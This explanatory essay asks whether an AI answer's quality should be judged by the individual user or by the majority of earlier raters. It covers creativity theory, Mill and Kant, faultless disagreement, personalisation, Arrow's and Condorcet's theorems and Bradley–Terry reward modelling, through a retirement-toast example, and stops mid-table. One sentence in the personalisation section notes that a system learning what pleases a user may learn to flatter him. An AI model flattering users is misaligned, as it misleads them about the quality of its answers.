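# Who should judge whether a generated answer is good: the individual user or the majority of previous users

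## What it means to ask who judges an answer

Generative AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, write text or make images in response to a person's request. Their developers need a standard for telling good answers from bad ones because they train and test the systems against it. People disagree about what a good answer is for many requests, especially when the task is creative or the answer is unconventional, meaning that it differs from what most people would expect. A developer can use the individual judgement, which is the verdict of the user who asked, or the majority judgement, which is the verdict of more than half of the earlier users or raters. Developers can also let experts decide, or split the decision among different judges.

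Suppose a man has to give a toast for Ruth, who is retiring from the accounts department, and he asks a chatbot for one line. It writes: "Ruth is leaving us. Nobody has told the stapler." He laughs and copies it onto a card. The developer then shows the line to a hundred people who have asked for toasts before, next to a second line that thanks Ruth for thirty-one years of hard work and wishes her a happy rest. Eighty of them pick the second line, and several call the first one cold. The developer cannot settle whether to train on the man's judgment or the majority's by rereading the line.

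### Useful to whom

Psychologists who study creativity met this difficulty long before chatbots existed. They usually define a creative product as one that is both new and useful. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, calls this by far the most common definition, and Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who traced its history in the same year, call it "the standard definition". Some writers say "effective", "valuable", "fitting" or "appropriate" instead of "useful", but they agree that novelty alone is not enough. Simonton's example is an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which would be highly original but unable to fly.

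Simonton adds surprise as a third criterion and defines creativity as novelty times utility times surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the stapler line scores 0.8 for both novelty and surprise, its creativity is 0.58 when the man who asked for it puts its utility at 0.9, but 0.06 when the eighty put its utility at 0.1. The ninefold difference comes entirely from whose estimate of utility is used.

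Runco and Jaeger wrote that the standard definition of creativity supplies the criteria but "does not say anything about who is to judge each". Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, quotes the remark and distinguishes two things that the definition leaves open. One is the norm, because effectiveness always means effectiveness for some goal or by some set of values. The other is the judge who applies the norm. Colin compares Betty, a New Caledonian crow that built a tool to reach food, with Vincent van Gogh. Betty's tool was new to her and got her the food, so no further opinion is needed. Van Gogh's standing depends on the history of art and the norms of today's critics. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, asked to whom a product must be new and appropriate, and answered that experts in the field should decide.

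An older definition did include a judge. Runco and Jaeger credit the psychologist Morris Stein with the first clear account of creativity, in 1953. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Stein required the novel work to be accepted as "tenable or useful or satisfying by a group in some point in ...". By that test the man's laughter counts for little, since one person is not a group. But the group need not be a majority, so the twenty people who preferred the stapler line would also qualify, as would the guests at Ruth's party. The phrase about time also allows for later changes of mind. Colin reports that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi even argued that Van Gogh became creative after his death, when enough art experts had come to value the paintings.

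Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, objects to leaving the verdict to outsiders. Her example is a cocktail with anchovies that satisfies only the person who mixed it. She counts the recipe as creative for its maker, whatever other drinkers think, and points out that Stein himself distinguished an internal from an external frame of reference. But her argument is about the maker, and the man with the toast only commissioned the line. That puts him somewhere between the maker and the audience, a position that none of these definitions covers.

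Usefulness here means how well an answer serves the purpose of the person who asked for it. Quality is broader and means how good the answer is, including merits such as wit or beauty that serve no further purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Berys Gaut, between being good and being good of its kind. A new method of torture, for example, can be good as a method of torture without being good. Similarly, the stapler line could be good deadpan comedy but useless as a toast if the room falls silent. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, notes that some researchers would drop value from the definition of creativity because judgements of it are subjective and change over time. Developers cannot ignore value, because people want a chatbot's toasts to be good as well as new.

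### How AI research took over the gap

Computer scientists borrowed the definition of creativity, along with the open question of what its terms mean. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a consensus that creative responses are novel and useful, but continuing disagreement over the meaning of both words.

An early application to generative AI came from *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2023), which treats two familiar faults of language models as failures to balance novelty and usefulness. A model hallucinates when it favours novelty too much and repeats its training data when it favours usefulness too much. It may, for example, describe a nonexistent corrosion-resistant building material in an article on underwater cities, or begin a supposedly new story with the opening of *A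 Tale of Two Cities*. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that developers let users set the mix of novelty and usefulness they want, and that researchers evaluate outputs by expert judgement. It gives no rule for cases where the user and the experts disagree, as they would if the man turned the novelty setting up, got the stapler line and loved it, but a panel of speechwriters marked it down.

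Some research in late 2026 still did not ask who judges quality. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to write short prompts that make another model more creative. It addresses the question "novel to whom?" by measuring how far the second model's answers are from those it gives without help, but it does not address the matching question about quality. During training, a reward model (a model trained on past judgements to score new answers) supplies the quality score. In the final test, a different language model scores quality using six fixed criteria, such as coherence and clarity, plus one to three that yet another model wrote for the particular request. For a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the extra criteria were emotional resonance and narrative economy. Using models is practical because the test produces 64 answers to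 each of 100 requests for every method, which would be expensive to have people read, but it means that no one who wanted such a story helped judge whether the stories were good.

### Standards, knowledge and authority

"Who should judge?" combines three separate questions: what standards make an answer good, who is best placed to know whether an answer meets them, and who has the authority to settle the matter. The person with that authority need not be the one who knows most. A football referee's decision stands even when viewers at home get a better view of the ball from a replay.

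An experienced speechwriter may be the best person to predict whether the guests will laugh at the toast, but that doesn't give the speechwriter the right to choose what the man says about his colleague. A company that runs a chatbot on its own website may be entitled to forbid jokes, even though it knows nothing about Ruth. People who argue for the majority are especially likely to confuse knowledge with authority. Evidence can support or undermine the claim that eighty people out of a hundred are probably right, because that is a claim about knowledge. Whether the eighty should get their way is a question of authority, and the answer could be yes even if they had poor taste.

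### Answers that need no vote

For some requests, the question of who should judge does not arise. The psychologist Teresa Amabile distinguished algorithmic tasks, which have a clear path to a single correct solution, from heuristic tasks, which do not. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the difference with an equation and an advertising campaign. The clearest example of an algorithmic task is a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can check. The checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how many users find the theorem hard to believe. Taste matters only when someone asks whether the proof is elegant or helps a student understand.

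Most requests mix requirements that can be checked with matters of taste. Ruth worked for thirty-one years, not thirty, her name has one correct spelling, and the man asked for a single line. A developer can check these first and leave only the rest to taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of how well AI models recognise good creative writing, followed this order. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the machine-written answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request before human raters scored the others for creativity.

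Errors are harder to separate from matters of taste than that procedure suggests, and unconventional answers are often the hard cases. The stapler line doesn't invite anyone to raise a glass, which one reader will consider a failure to write a toast and another will take as the joke.

### Private answers and shared ones

It also matters how many people have to live with the result. The man can reject the line and ask for another without making any other user worse off, and if he likes it, none of the eighty has to say it aloud. Two strangers can make the same request and receive opposite answers without conflict, so a private answer requires no collective choice. The guests do have to sit through the toast, but they are his audience, not the chatbot's earlier users.

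Other outputs must be the same for everyone, such as a town's slogan or the message a firm prints on all its retirement cards. Somebody has to choose for the whole group, so it makes sense to ask how many people each option would please.

A chatbot's default, meaning its behaviour when the user has expressed no preference, belongs with the slogan and the cards. The man typed one sentence and said nothing about humour, so the system had to choose a tone for him, as it did for everyone else who told it equally little. Even a private answer therefore usually starts from a shared default. Letting each user decide settles what happens after the first draft, but not what the first draft should be.

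### From votes to a score

Developers gather verdicts in several ways. The simplest is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Clicking takes almost no effort, and the verdict comes from the person who made the request. But only some users click, and each click rates one answer in isolation. A thumbs up for the stapler line does not show whether the man would have liked another line more.

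In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. *UniCreative* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring comparisons in creative writing. The field lacks the definitive ground truth that mathematics and code have. Comparisons are also harder for writing systems to exploit, for example by padding their answers, than models that score one answer at a time.

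Developers also pay people to rate answers. *Beyond Correctness* used eleven annotators from a professional annotation service, who passed a writing test and took eight hours of training. They scored each answer from 0, for fundamentally flawed or off-topic work, to 3, for work creative enough to publish. A pair of answers entered the final set of 1,800 only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. If the third annotator disagreed, the pair's label did not change. The requests came from outlines by two writing instructors, which a language model expanded, so no annotator needed an answer for their own use. They could judge quality but could only imagine usefulness, in the sense of serving the purpose of the person who asked.

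These verdicts, whatever their source, cover only answers that already exist, and a chatbot writes new ones all day. Developers use the reward model to score answers that no person has read. They show it many past comparisons and adjust it until it tends to give the winner of each pair a higher number than the loser. *LitBench* (2025), a collection of human preferences between short stories, states the underlying position that language models lack the emotions people draw on to judge writing and have to learn from aggregated human preferences instead.

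Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these numbers to change how the chatbot writes. In the version that Albalak and colleagues adopt for their own training, the model produces a group of answers to one request, eight for instance, and each answer receives a score *r*. The training program compares each score with the rest of its group:

*advantage* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

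Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose *r* is the reward model's score, and eight toasts average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the stapler line scores 0.5, its advantage is −1.5. After many such training steps, the chatbot writes fewer lines like it for everyone, including the man who would have loved one.

How well a reward model can replace human readers depends on the kind of answer. *Beyond Correctness* cites 95% accuracy for reward models on a standard test that mainly involves factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions. On the paper's own pairs, where neither answer had an obvious error, four reward models of the common type, which output a score directly, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three models that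 write out their reasoning before they choose did better overall, with results between 50.3% and 81.8% depending on the model and the language. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, the test was made easier by leaving out pairs on which the annotators gave no clear verdict.

In ordinary use, nobody assembles a hundred people to compare two toasts, as in the example. No earlier user has read the line about the stapler, so "most people would dislike it" is a forecast from votes people cast on other answers, usually to other requests. The man's own verdict is also a forecast until he reads the line. But the earlier users will never see it, while he will read it within seconds and can then say if the forecast was wrong.

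## The case for the individual user

### What the user knows

The best-known argument for letting the man with the toast decide comes from political philosophy. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives wherever the results fall mainly on themselves, partly because he thought even ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anybody else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or which they may misapply even when true. The eighty raters presumably assumed that people like a warm toast at a retirement party. That may be true of most parties, but the man may know that Ruth has been rude about every sentimental card the department ever bought.

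Mill also explained why majorities do worse on private matters than on public ones. When people vote on conduct that affects everyone, each judges their own interests, so the majority is right more often than not. When they judge how somebody else should live, they can at best give an opinion about what is good for that person, and Mill thought they were about as likely to be wrong as right. He added that they often consider only what they would like for themselves. The eighty were in a similar position. They had no party to attend, so they may have picked the toast they would rather give or receive.

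The argument applies only where the man has special knowledge. He knows Ruth and what amuses him, but he may be a poor judge of whether forty accountants will laugh. Mill allowed for this by treating custom as evidence of what experience had taught other people. He thought it deserved some deference, though that experience might be too narrow or might not suit an unusual person. Others could offer a person advice and even press it on him, as long as "he himself is the final judge". A chatbot could apply this principle by telling the man that most people found the line cold, and then letting him use it.

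### Why choosing matters

Mill's second argument would hold even if the eighty knew better. He thought that perception, judgement and taste grow only with use, as muscles do, and that people use them only when they make a choice. Someone who does something because it is customary makes no choice. Mill conceded that such a person might still end up on a good path, but thought they would be worth less as a human being for having been led there.

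People also differ in taste, and Mill thought this was reason enough not to shape everyone on one model. A man can't get a pair of boots to fit, he wrote, unless a bootmaker measures him or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and people's minds vary at least as much as their feet. He thought the rest of society also gained from letting people differ, because unoriginal people can't see the use of something original until somebody shows it to them.

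Mill was attacking laws and social pressure, however, and a chatbot that drafts a conventional toast imposes neither. The man can ignore the draft and write his own. Mill's argument is stronger when the system cannot produce the unconventional line, or when training has made such lines so rare that few users ever see one. It is weaker the more a choice affects other people. If the joke would humiliate Ruth, Mill would not have treated it as the man's own business.

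### Why a hundred voices prove nothing

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), reached a similar conclusion about independence without relying on people's knowledge of their own circumstances. He argued that other people's pleasure is the wrong kind of evidence. A man who sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town has good reason to doubt his eyes, because other people can observe on his behalf. But they cannot enjoy a poem on his behalf, and if it leaves him cold, "a hundred voices" praising it will not prove that it is beautiful. At most, their praise may lead him to pretend to like it or to wonder whether he has read enough poetry. Critics' rules cannot prove that it is beautiful either. Kant compared them to a list of a dish's ingredients, since a diner who likes every ingredient still has to taste the dish.

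Kant's example of independence is a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful and will not let the public or his friends talk him out of it. He may adapt to their taste because he wants recognition, while privately thinking them wrong. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he voluntarily drops his early opinion. Kant thus accepts that a person's first verdict can be wrong, but holds that he must correct it by his own judgement. The man with the toast might also change his mind if he rereads the card the next morning.

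Kant does not support the idea that a line can be good for one person and bad for another. He allowed such differences only in what he called the agreeable, such as the smell of a flower, which delights one person and gives another a headache. Someone who calls the flower beautiful demands that everyone agree, even though no proof or vote could make them. On this view, the man who says "I like it" needs nobody's agreement, but if he says the line is beautifully made, he implies that the eighty ought to think so too. Kant therefore gives a developer a reason to ask people for their own response instead of a guess about how others would respond, but no reason to apply a different standard to each user. His argument also does not cover usefulness, since whether a line works as a toast depends on what toasts are for.

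### Can both sides be right?

Some philosophers of language defend the possibility of faultless disagreement, which Kant ruled out. In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper for a London meeting in 2003, Kölbel defines it as a case in which A believes a claim, B believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter. Most people would say that neither needs correcting.

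Yet a short proof seems to show that this is impossible. It assumes that a claim is true exactly when things are as it states, and that believing something untrue is a mistake. If the stapler line is funny, the raters who deny it believe something untrue, so they are mistaken. If it isn't funny, the man is mistaken. Either way somebody is wrong, and the same reasoning works for any claim.

If "funny" means "funny to me", the man and the raters never disagreed. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that they would then contradict each other no more than two people do when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". But people do answer "No, it wasn't" when a friend calls a joke funny, and they would not say that to a friend who only reported being amused. MacFarlane called fish sticks delicious when he was ten, and he now thinks he disagrees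 with that boy, not just that his taste buds have changed.

Kölbel accepts that the two sides contradict each other but changes the proof's second assumption. For him, a mistake is believing something untrue from one's own perspective, and people's perspectives on matters of taste depend partly on how they respond. "The line is funny" can then be true from the man's perspective and false from the raters', and each side believes what it should. The number of chairs in a room is the same from every perspective, so people who disagree about it still can't both be right.

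In MacFarlane's version, whether the man spoke accurately depends on the standard of taste of whoever is assessing his claim. By his own standard, he spoke accurately and the raters did not, and by theirs the reverse is true. Their dispute counts as a real disagreement because no single standard makes both sides accurate.

If either account is right, the size of the majority is no evidence that the man is wrong about whether the line is funny. But the raters are not wrong either, and knowing that neither side is wrong does not help a developer choose a default for the next user, who may share the raters' taste.

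The main objection is that people argue about taste as though somebody could be wrong. They give reasons, get annoyed and sometimes change their minds. Kölbel discusses a version by the philosopher Huw Price, who argued that people discuss their disagreements because they assume one side is wrong, and that they learn from each other by doing so. Kölbel replies that this assumption makes sense only for some subjects, and that even disputes about taste can involve plain mistakes. In one example, a man ranks two film actresses after forgetting what one of them looked like. Similarly, a rater who took "Ruth is leaving us" for a death notice might enjoy the stapler line once someone explained it.

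MacFarlane adds a social explanation. People want their friends to laugh at their jokes, and they want to find their friends' jokes funny. Because disagreement is uncomfortable, arguing pushes their tastes closer together, even if no neutral fact settles who was right.

That explains why people argue, but not why a disagreement should ever make anyone doubt their own judgement. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that ordinary disagreements sometimes give people a reason to revise their beliefs, but faultless ones never could. Other philosophers still think one side has the facts wrong. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, holds that in some of these cases one person believes something false but has followed the rules for forming beliefs properly. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that faultless disagreement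 is compatible with realism about taste. On these views, the man could be blameless but wrong, so it would matter again whether the eighty were a good guide to the truth. Kölbel finds such positions puzzling because they imply that a person can reason flawlessly from all the relevant evidence and still reach a false conclusion. The dispute remains open, so it would be unwise to rest the whole case for the individual user on faultless disagreement.

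### Creativity on a personal scale

Creativity researchers have a separate reason to use one person as the standard. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces one that nobody has had before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but Boden still counts the girl's remark as truly imaginative, unless an adult had been giving her the ideas she combined. By the same reasoning, a rater who has heard a dozen stapler jokes has no grounds for telling the man that this one isn't new to him.

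For Boden, though, only newness is relative to the person. An idea still has to be valuable, and she observes that values change over time, differ between groups and underlie many arguments about creativity. She doesn't give the person who had the idea the last word on its value. The eighty could accept that the line was new to the man and still deny that it was good.

The psychologists James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto go further with mini-c, the smallest of their four levels of creativity. On a page published by Arizona State University, Beghetto describes it as any new and personally meaningful experience, insight, observation or interpretation, and calls it "self-recognized creativity". Kaufman (2023) writes in *From Tiny to Small* that it counts even if it means nothing to other people. At this level, one person judges both newness and value.

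Kaufman, with John Baer, also wanted experts to decide whether a product is creative. The two positions are compatible because mini-c is only the first level of creativity. In Kaufman's account, a person may reach the next level, little-c, after sharing the work and getting some recognition from family, peers or mentors.

Mini-c includes interpretations, so it may apply to the man even though he didn't write the line. He may have read into it an affectionate joke about an office that cannot function without Ruth. That would be a small piece of creativity on his part, but it would not show that the chatbot had been creative.

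### The average user

In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (June 2026), Gârbacea argues that chatbot developers who merge everyone's preferences into one reward signal are designing for an "average user" who matches no real person well. On this view, when one person wants a short definition and another wants a long explanation with examples, both are right about what would help them. Many differences between users are of this kind rather than disputes about quality.

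In the paper's main example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Training on the pooled votes pushes the model towards directness, and the 40% get a worse tool. The other 60% get exactly what they wanted, so the example does not quite show that the average user is nobody. The claim becomes stronger when a request involves several preferences. If users split 60 to 40 on directness, formality and length, and the three preferences are unrelated, the answer that suits the majority on each count suits only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of users on all three. With ten such preferences, the figure falls below 1%. Real preferences tend to cluster, so the true decline is probably less steep.

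Averaging users' preferences can also produce an answer that suits nobody. If half the users want 50 words and half want 250, an answer of 150 words may please neither group. A majority vote between the two lengths would at least satisfy one group.

Personalisation, or adapting answers to what is known or inferred about each user, could in principle satisfy everyone in the 60/40 case, but only if the system correctly identifies what each user wants. If it is right for 70 users in 100, it satisfies ten more than the single default would. If it is right for only 55, the developer would have done better to give everyone direct answers. With the 80/20 split over the toast, the system would have to be right for more than 80 users in 100 to beat the majority's choice. Whether it can learn a person's taste that well from a few ratings is an empirical question.

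Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models over unpersonalised ones on the LaMP benchmark. This is evidence that knowing the user helps, but it doesn't show how much it helps with jokes, poems or other things on which tastes differ sharply.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

The paper also appeals to a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no rule can always meet four conditions together:

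- The collective ranking is consistent, so that if it places X above Y and Y above Z, it also places X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

A small example shows where majority voting fails. Three colleagues have to choose one toast for Ruth from the stapler line, the thank-you and a short poem:

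| Colleague | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Stapler | Thank-you | Poem |
| Ben | Thank-you | Poem | Stapler |
| Carla | Poem | Stapler | Thank-you |

Anna and Carla prefer the stapler line to the thank-you. Anna and Ben prefer the thank-you to the poem. Ben and Carla prefer the poem to the stapler line. Each toast loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no toast that a majority prefers to both of the others.

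Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not transfer directly to chatbots. Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine rankings of a fixed set of options, while RLHF fits a continuous reward function to uncertain comparisons. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking cannot be circular. But the conflict remains. If raters compare the three toasts equally often, a standard reward model can do no better than score them the same, and if they compare some pairs more often, the winner may depend on which pairs those are.

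Arrow's theorem supports only the modest claim that every way of combining preferences involves a choice about whose preferences count and how. That claim is sound, but it is not an argument for personalisation. Gârbacea's conclusion refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which is more than Arrow proved, because a developer can have good principles for giving up one of the four conditions. The theorem also has no bearing on the 60/40 example, because majority voting between two options meets all four conditions, and a private toast needs no collective ranking anyway.

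### How a chatbot learns one person's taste

The simplest method is to add information about the user to the model's prompt. The man's profile might record that he likes deadpan humour and include two cards he wrote earlier. Nobody has to retrain the model, but the length of the prompt is limited, so the system has to condense a long history and loses detail. Gârbacea also doubts that such notes can change much beyond the surface features of an answer.

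A second method represents each user as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system updates as the person rates, edits or rejects answers. Users with similar tastes get similar lists. A third method adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each user. The main model stays the same for everybody, and the system loads a user's adapter when that user starts a conversation.

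Developers can also personalise the reward model by dividing its score in two:

*score for this user* = *shared score* + *personal adjustment*

If the man's history justified an adjustment of +2.5 for deadpan lines, the stapler line's score for him would rise from 0.5 to 3.0, moving it from one of the worst candidates to one of the best. Even when the individual judges, the system still relies on earlier users in practice. Their ratings provide the shared part of the score and inform much of what the system infers about a new user, whose own early ratings mean little until the system can compare them with those of similar users.

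### Cost, common standards and changing minds

Critics say that separate models for billions of people would cost too much. Gârbacea answers that adapters make separate models unnecessary, and points to S-LoRA, which serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. Some methods also need only a few examples from each user. This is a good answer on computing cost but a weaker one on new users, about whom the system knows nothing. Gârbacea acknowledges that problem and leaves it to engineers.

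A second worry is that if a chatbot behaves differently for everyone, regulators have no common standard to check it against. Gârbacea would personalise style and tone but keep accuracy and safety the same for all. That seems enough for a private toast, since the tone of its jokes matters little to the public. Political and moral questions are harder, because a change of emphasis can alter what a reader believes to be true.

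The third objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. People want different things when they are rushed, tired or curious, and they often choose something other than what they say they want. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as a liking for plain language, are fairly stable, and that a system should model the changeable ones separately. But a more elaborate model needs more evidence, and one person provides a limited amount; the man may ask for a retirement toast only once in his life. Even when his approval is reliable, it can mislead, because a system that learns what pleases him may learn to flatter him.

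Gârbacea sees a benefit in a personalised model automatically applying what it has learned, because users no longer have to keep rewording their requests. Mill would have seen this as a loss, since a person who always gets the expected answer has less to choose from. Gârbacea also warns that a system that fits people's current tastes too closely may remove the friction that leads them to develop new ones.

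Mill wrote that a man can also find boots that fit by choosing from a whole warehouse. A chatbot can offer a similar choice by showing the man five very different toasts, including the stapler line and the thank-you, and letting him pick one. He has to read four toasts he won't use, but the chatbot can offer them without any record of his past.

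## The case for the majority of previous users

The chatbot has to choose five toasts to show the man from the thousands it could write, and he hasn't rated any of them yet. The obvious guide is what earlier users liked. The case for following them rests on what creativity is, the arithmetic of voting and cost.

### Creativity as something other people confer

In the lecture *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, the psychologist Csikszentmihalyi (1997) defines creativity as an idea or action that changes the way people see, think or act. A person has to produce something new relative to the rules and earlier works of a domain, such as music or bookkeeping. The field, meaning the people who practise in the domain and have the power to change it, then has to accept what the person produced. This is why he argued that Van Gogh became creative only after his death. He compares the process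 to evolution, with the person supplying variation, the field selecting, and the domain passing on what survives.

Csikszentmihalyi first looked for creativity in people's minds. He followed a group of young artists in Chicago for years and found that some of the most promising gave up art, while others who seemed less gifted later produced acclaimed work. The women showed as much creative potential as the men, but twenty years later several of the men and none of the women had achieved outstanding recognition.

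Csikszentmihalyi concluded that an idea the field has not accepted may be original but is not yet creative. He argued that without some social judgement, nobody could tell creative ideas from bizarre ones. He thought it too metaphysical to ask whether Van Gogh would have been creative if nobody had ever come to appreciate his paintings. In *A Creative Dialog* (Csikszentmihalyi and Epstein, 1999), he told his fellow psychologist Robert Epstein that novelty, which Epstein studied, was only the ground for creativity. By this standard, the man's laughter shows at most that the stapler line is original.

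But a field is rarely a majority. Csikszentmihalyi's examples include the few leading physics professors who vouched for Einstein, and whom hundreds of millions of people then believed, and the 10,000 people in Manhattan who supposedly decide what belongs in modern art. Eighty people who once asked a chatbot for a toast have no such standing. The model comes closest to supporting the majority in mass culture, where the whole market decides which soft drinks and films last. A retirement toast is probably more like those products than like a theory in physics, so the argument has some force here.

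The women in Chicago are a harder problem for Csikszentmihalyi's model. If recognition makes a person creative, the field cannot have been wrong about them. Yet he concluded that external factors had held them back, which sounds like a criticism of the field. His model explains how ideas enter a culture, but it gives no reason to believe that the ideas left out were worse. It also requires a steady supply of new ideas, and a developer who trains a chatbot to write only what earlier users accepted cuts off that supply before anyone can choose from it.

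### How many judges cancel out error

The second argument doesn't depend on a theory of creativity. One reader may be tired, misread a word or dislike the subject. These factors bias different readers in different directions, so they have less effect on the judgment of a large group.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made this exact in 1785 with what is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and they vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anybody else's more likely. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

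*P*(*n*) = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* large enough for a majority. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

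If each voter is right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows when *p* is above one half, and 0 when *p* is below it. For example, if each of 11 voters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. If the first rater is right 60% of the time and 100 others copy that rater, the majority is also right 60% of the time. People who see each other's ratings influence one another, so a crowd's ratings usually hold less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

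Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard RLHF method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth.

### What "right" can mean for a toast

The theorem requires a right answer. A toast may not have one, but some questions about it do, such as whether forty accountants will laugh. People who have sat through retirement parties may well predict that better than chance, so a hundred of their opinions are worth having.

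It is less clear whether the line is good. If Schafer's realism about taste is correct, voters have a truth to find, but nobody can measure *p* without already knowing which lines are good. If most people misjudge a certain kind of line, as some researchers suspect they do with unconventional work, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If Kölbel and MacFarlane are correct, there may be no errors for voting to cancel out.

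"Right" could also mean right for the man. He shares the taste of the twenty, so one rater picked at random has a 20% chance of choosing the toast he prefers, while a majority vote of 11 raters has only about a 1% chance.

The theorem is most useful when "right" means "what most users prefer". If 60% of all users prefer the thank-you, a random sample of 101 will show a majority for it about 98% of the time, by the same formula. A developer can therefore learn from a small sample which default most people would like, but not whether the majority should decide.

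### One standard for everybody

One practical argument for relying on previous users is that it requires far fewer ratings. A developer might collect 100,000 comparisons and use them to serve ten million users. Asking each user for twenty ratings first would take 200 million ratings, most of them from people who only wanted help with a small task, such as writing a toast. A common standard also works for new users who have not yet rated anything.

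Relying on the majority's judgment also makes the system more predictable. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can test it once and expect roughly the same tone with later customers. Two colleagues who ask for help writing similar toasts get similar help, and neither has to wonder what the system has inferred about them.

Outsiders can also inspect a common standard if the developer gives them access. A researcher who suspects that a reward model gives lower scores to one group's humour can run a thousand jokes through it and publish the results. If the model were adjusted separately for each of ten million users, each user would see only their own results, and showing the same bias would require comparing private records.

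Any shared standard has these benefits, whoever sets it. A panel of speechwriters, for example, could write one that was just as cheap and predictable. If the standard comes from votes, the developer can also justify it by reporting how many people preferred each answer. However, that justification depends on how the developer counted the votes, which few chatbot users understand.

### How comparisons become scores

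A developer who wanted strict majority rule would need a vote on every possible pair of answers. Most reward models instead use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied to tournament results in 1929. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

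*P*(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula suits raters who all want the same thing but sometimes make mistakes. When raters want different things, training still produces a single score for each answer, so it has to resolve their disagreements. Halpern and colleagues explain that it does so by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the other options.

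The proof is short. Let *B*(*x*) be the share of comparisons that answer *x* wins against rivals picked at random. Training adjusts *r*(*x*) until no small change would improve the fit. The effect of a small change is proportional to the gap between the wins that the scores predict for *x* and the wins it really had, so at the best fit the gap is zero:

*B*(*x*) = average over rivals *z* of 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*z*)))

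The right-hand side is the same function for every answer, and it rises whenever *r*(*x*) rises, so one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to any answer. A real reward model has to score all possible answers with one set of parameters, so its ranking can contradict even a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can score *y* above *x* even when every rater prefers *x*.

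Many prominent developers also simplify the votes before training by labeling the majority's choice in each pair as correct and discarding the margin, so a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as a win by 99 to 1. An answer's score is then the share of rivals it beats by a majority. Ranking answers by this score is called the Copeland rule, and it can produce a different winner than ranking them by share of votes. The phrase "trained on human preferences" therefore does not mean "majority rule", and users can't tell from it which rule the developer applied.

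### Eleven users and three winners

Suppose eleven users each give three toasts a score out of ten. Toast A is the thank-you, B is the stapler line, and C is a mild joke about the office coffee.

| Users | A: thank-you | B: stapler line | C: coffee joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 6 | 7 |

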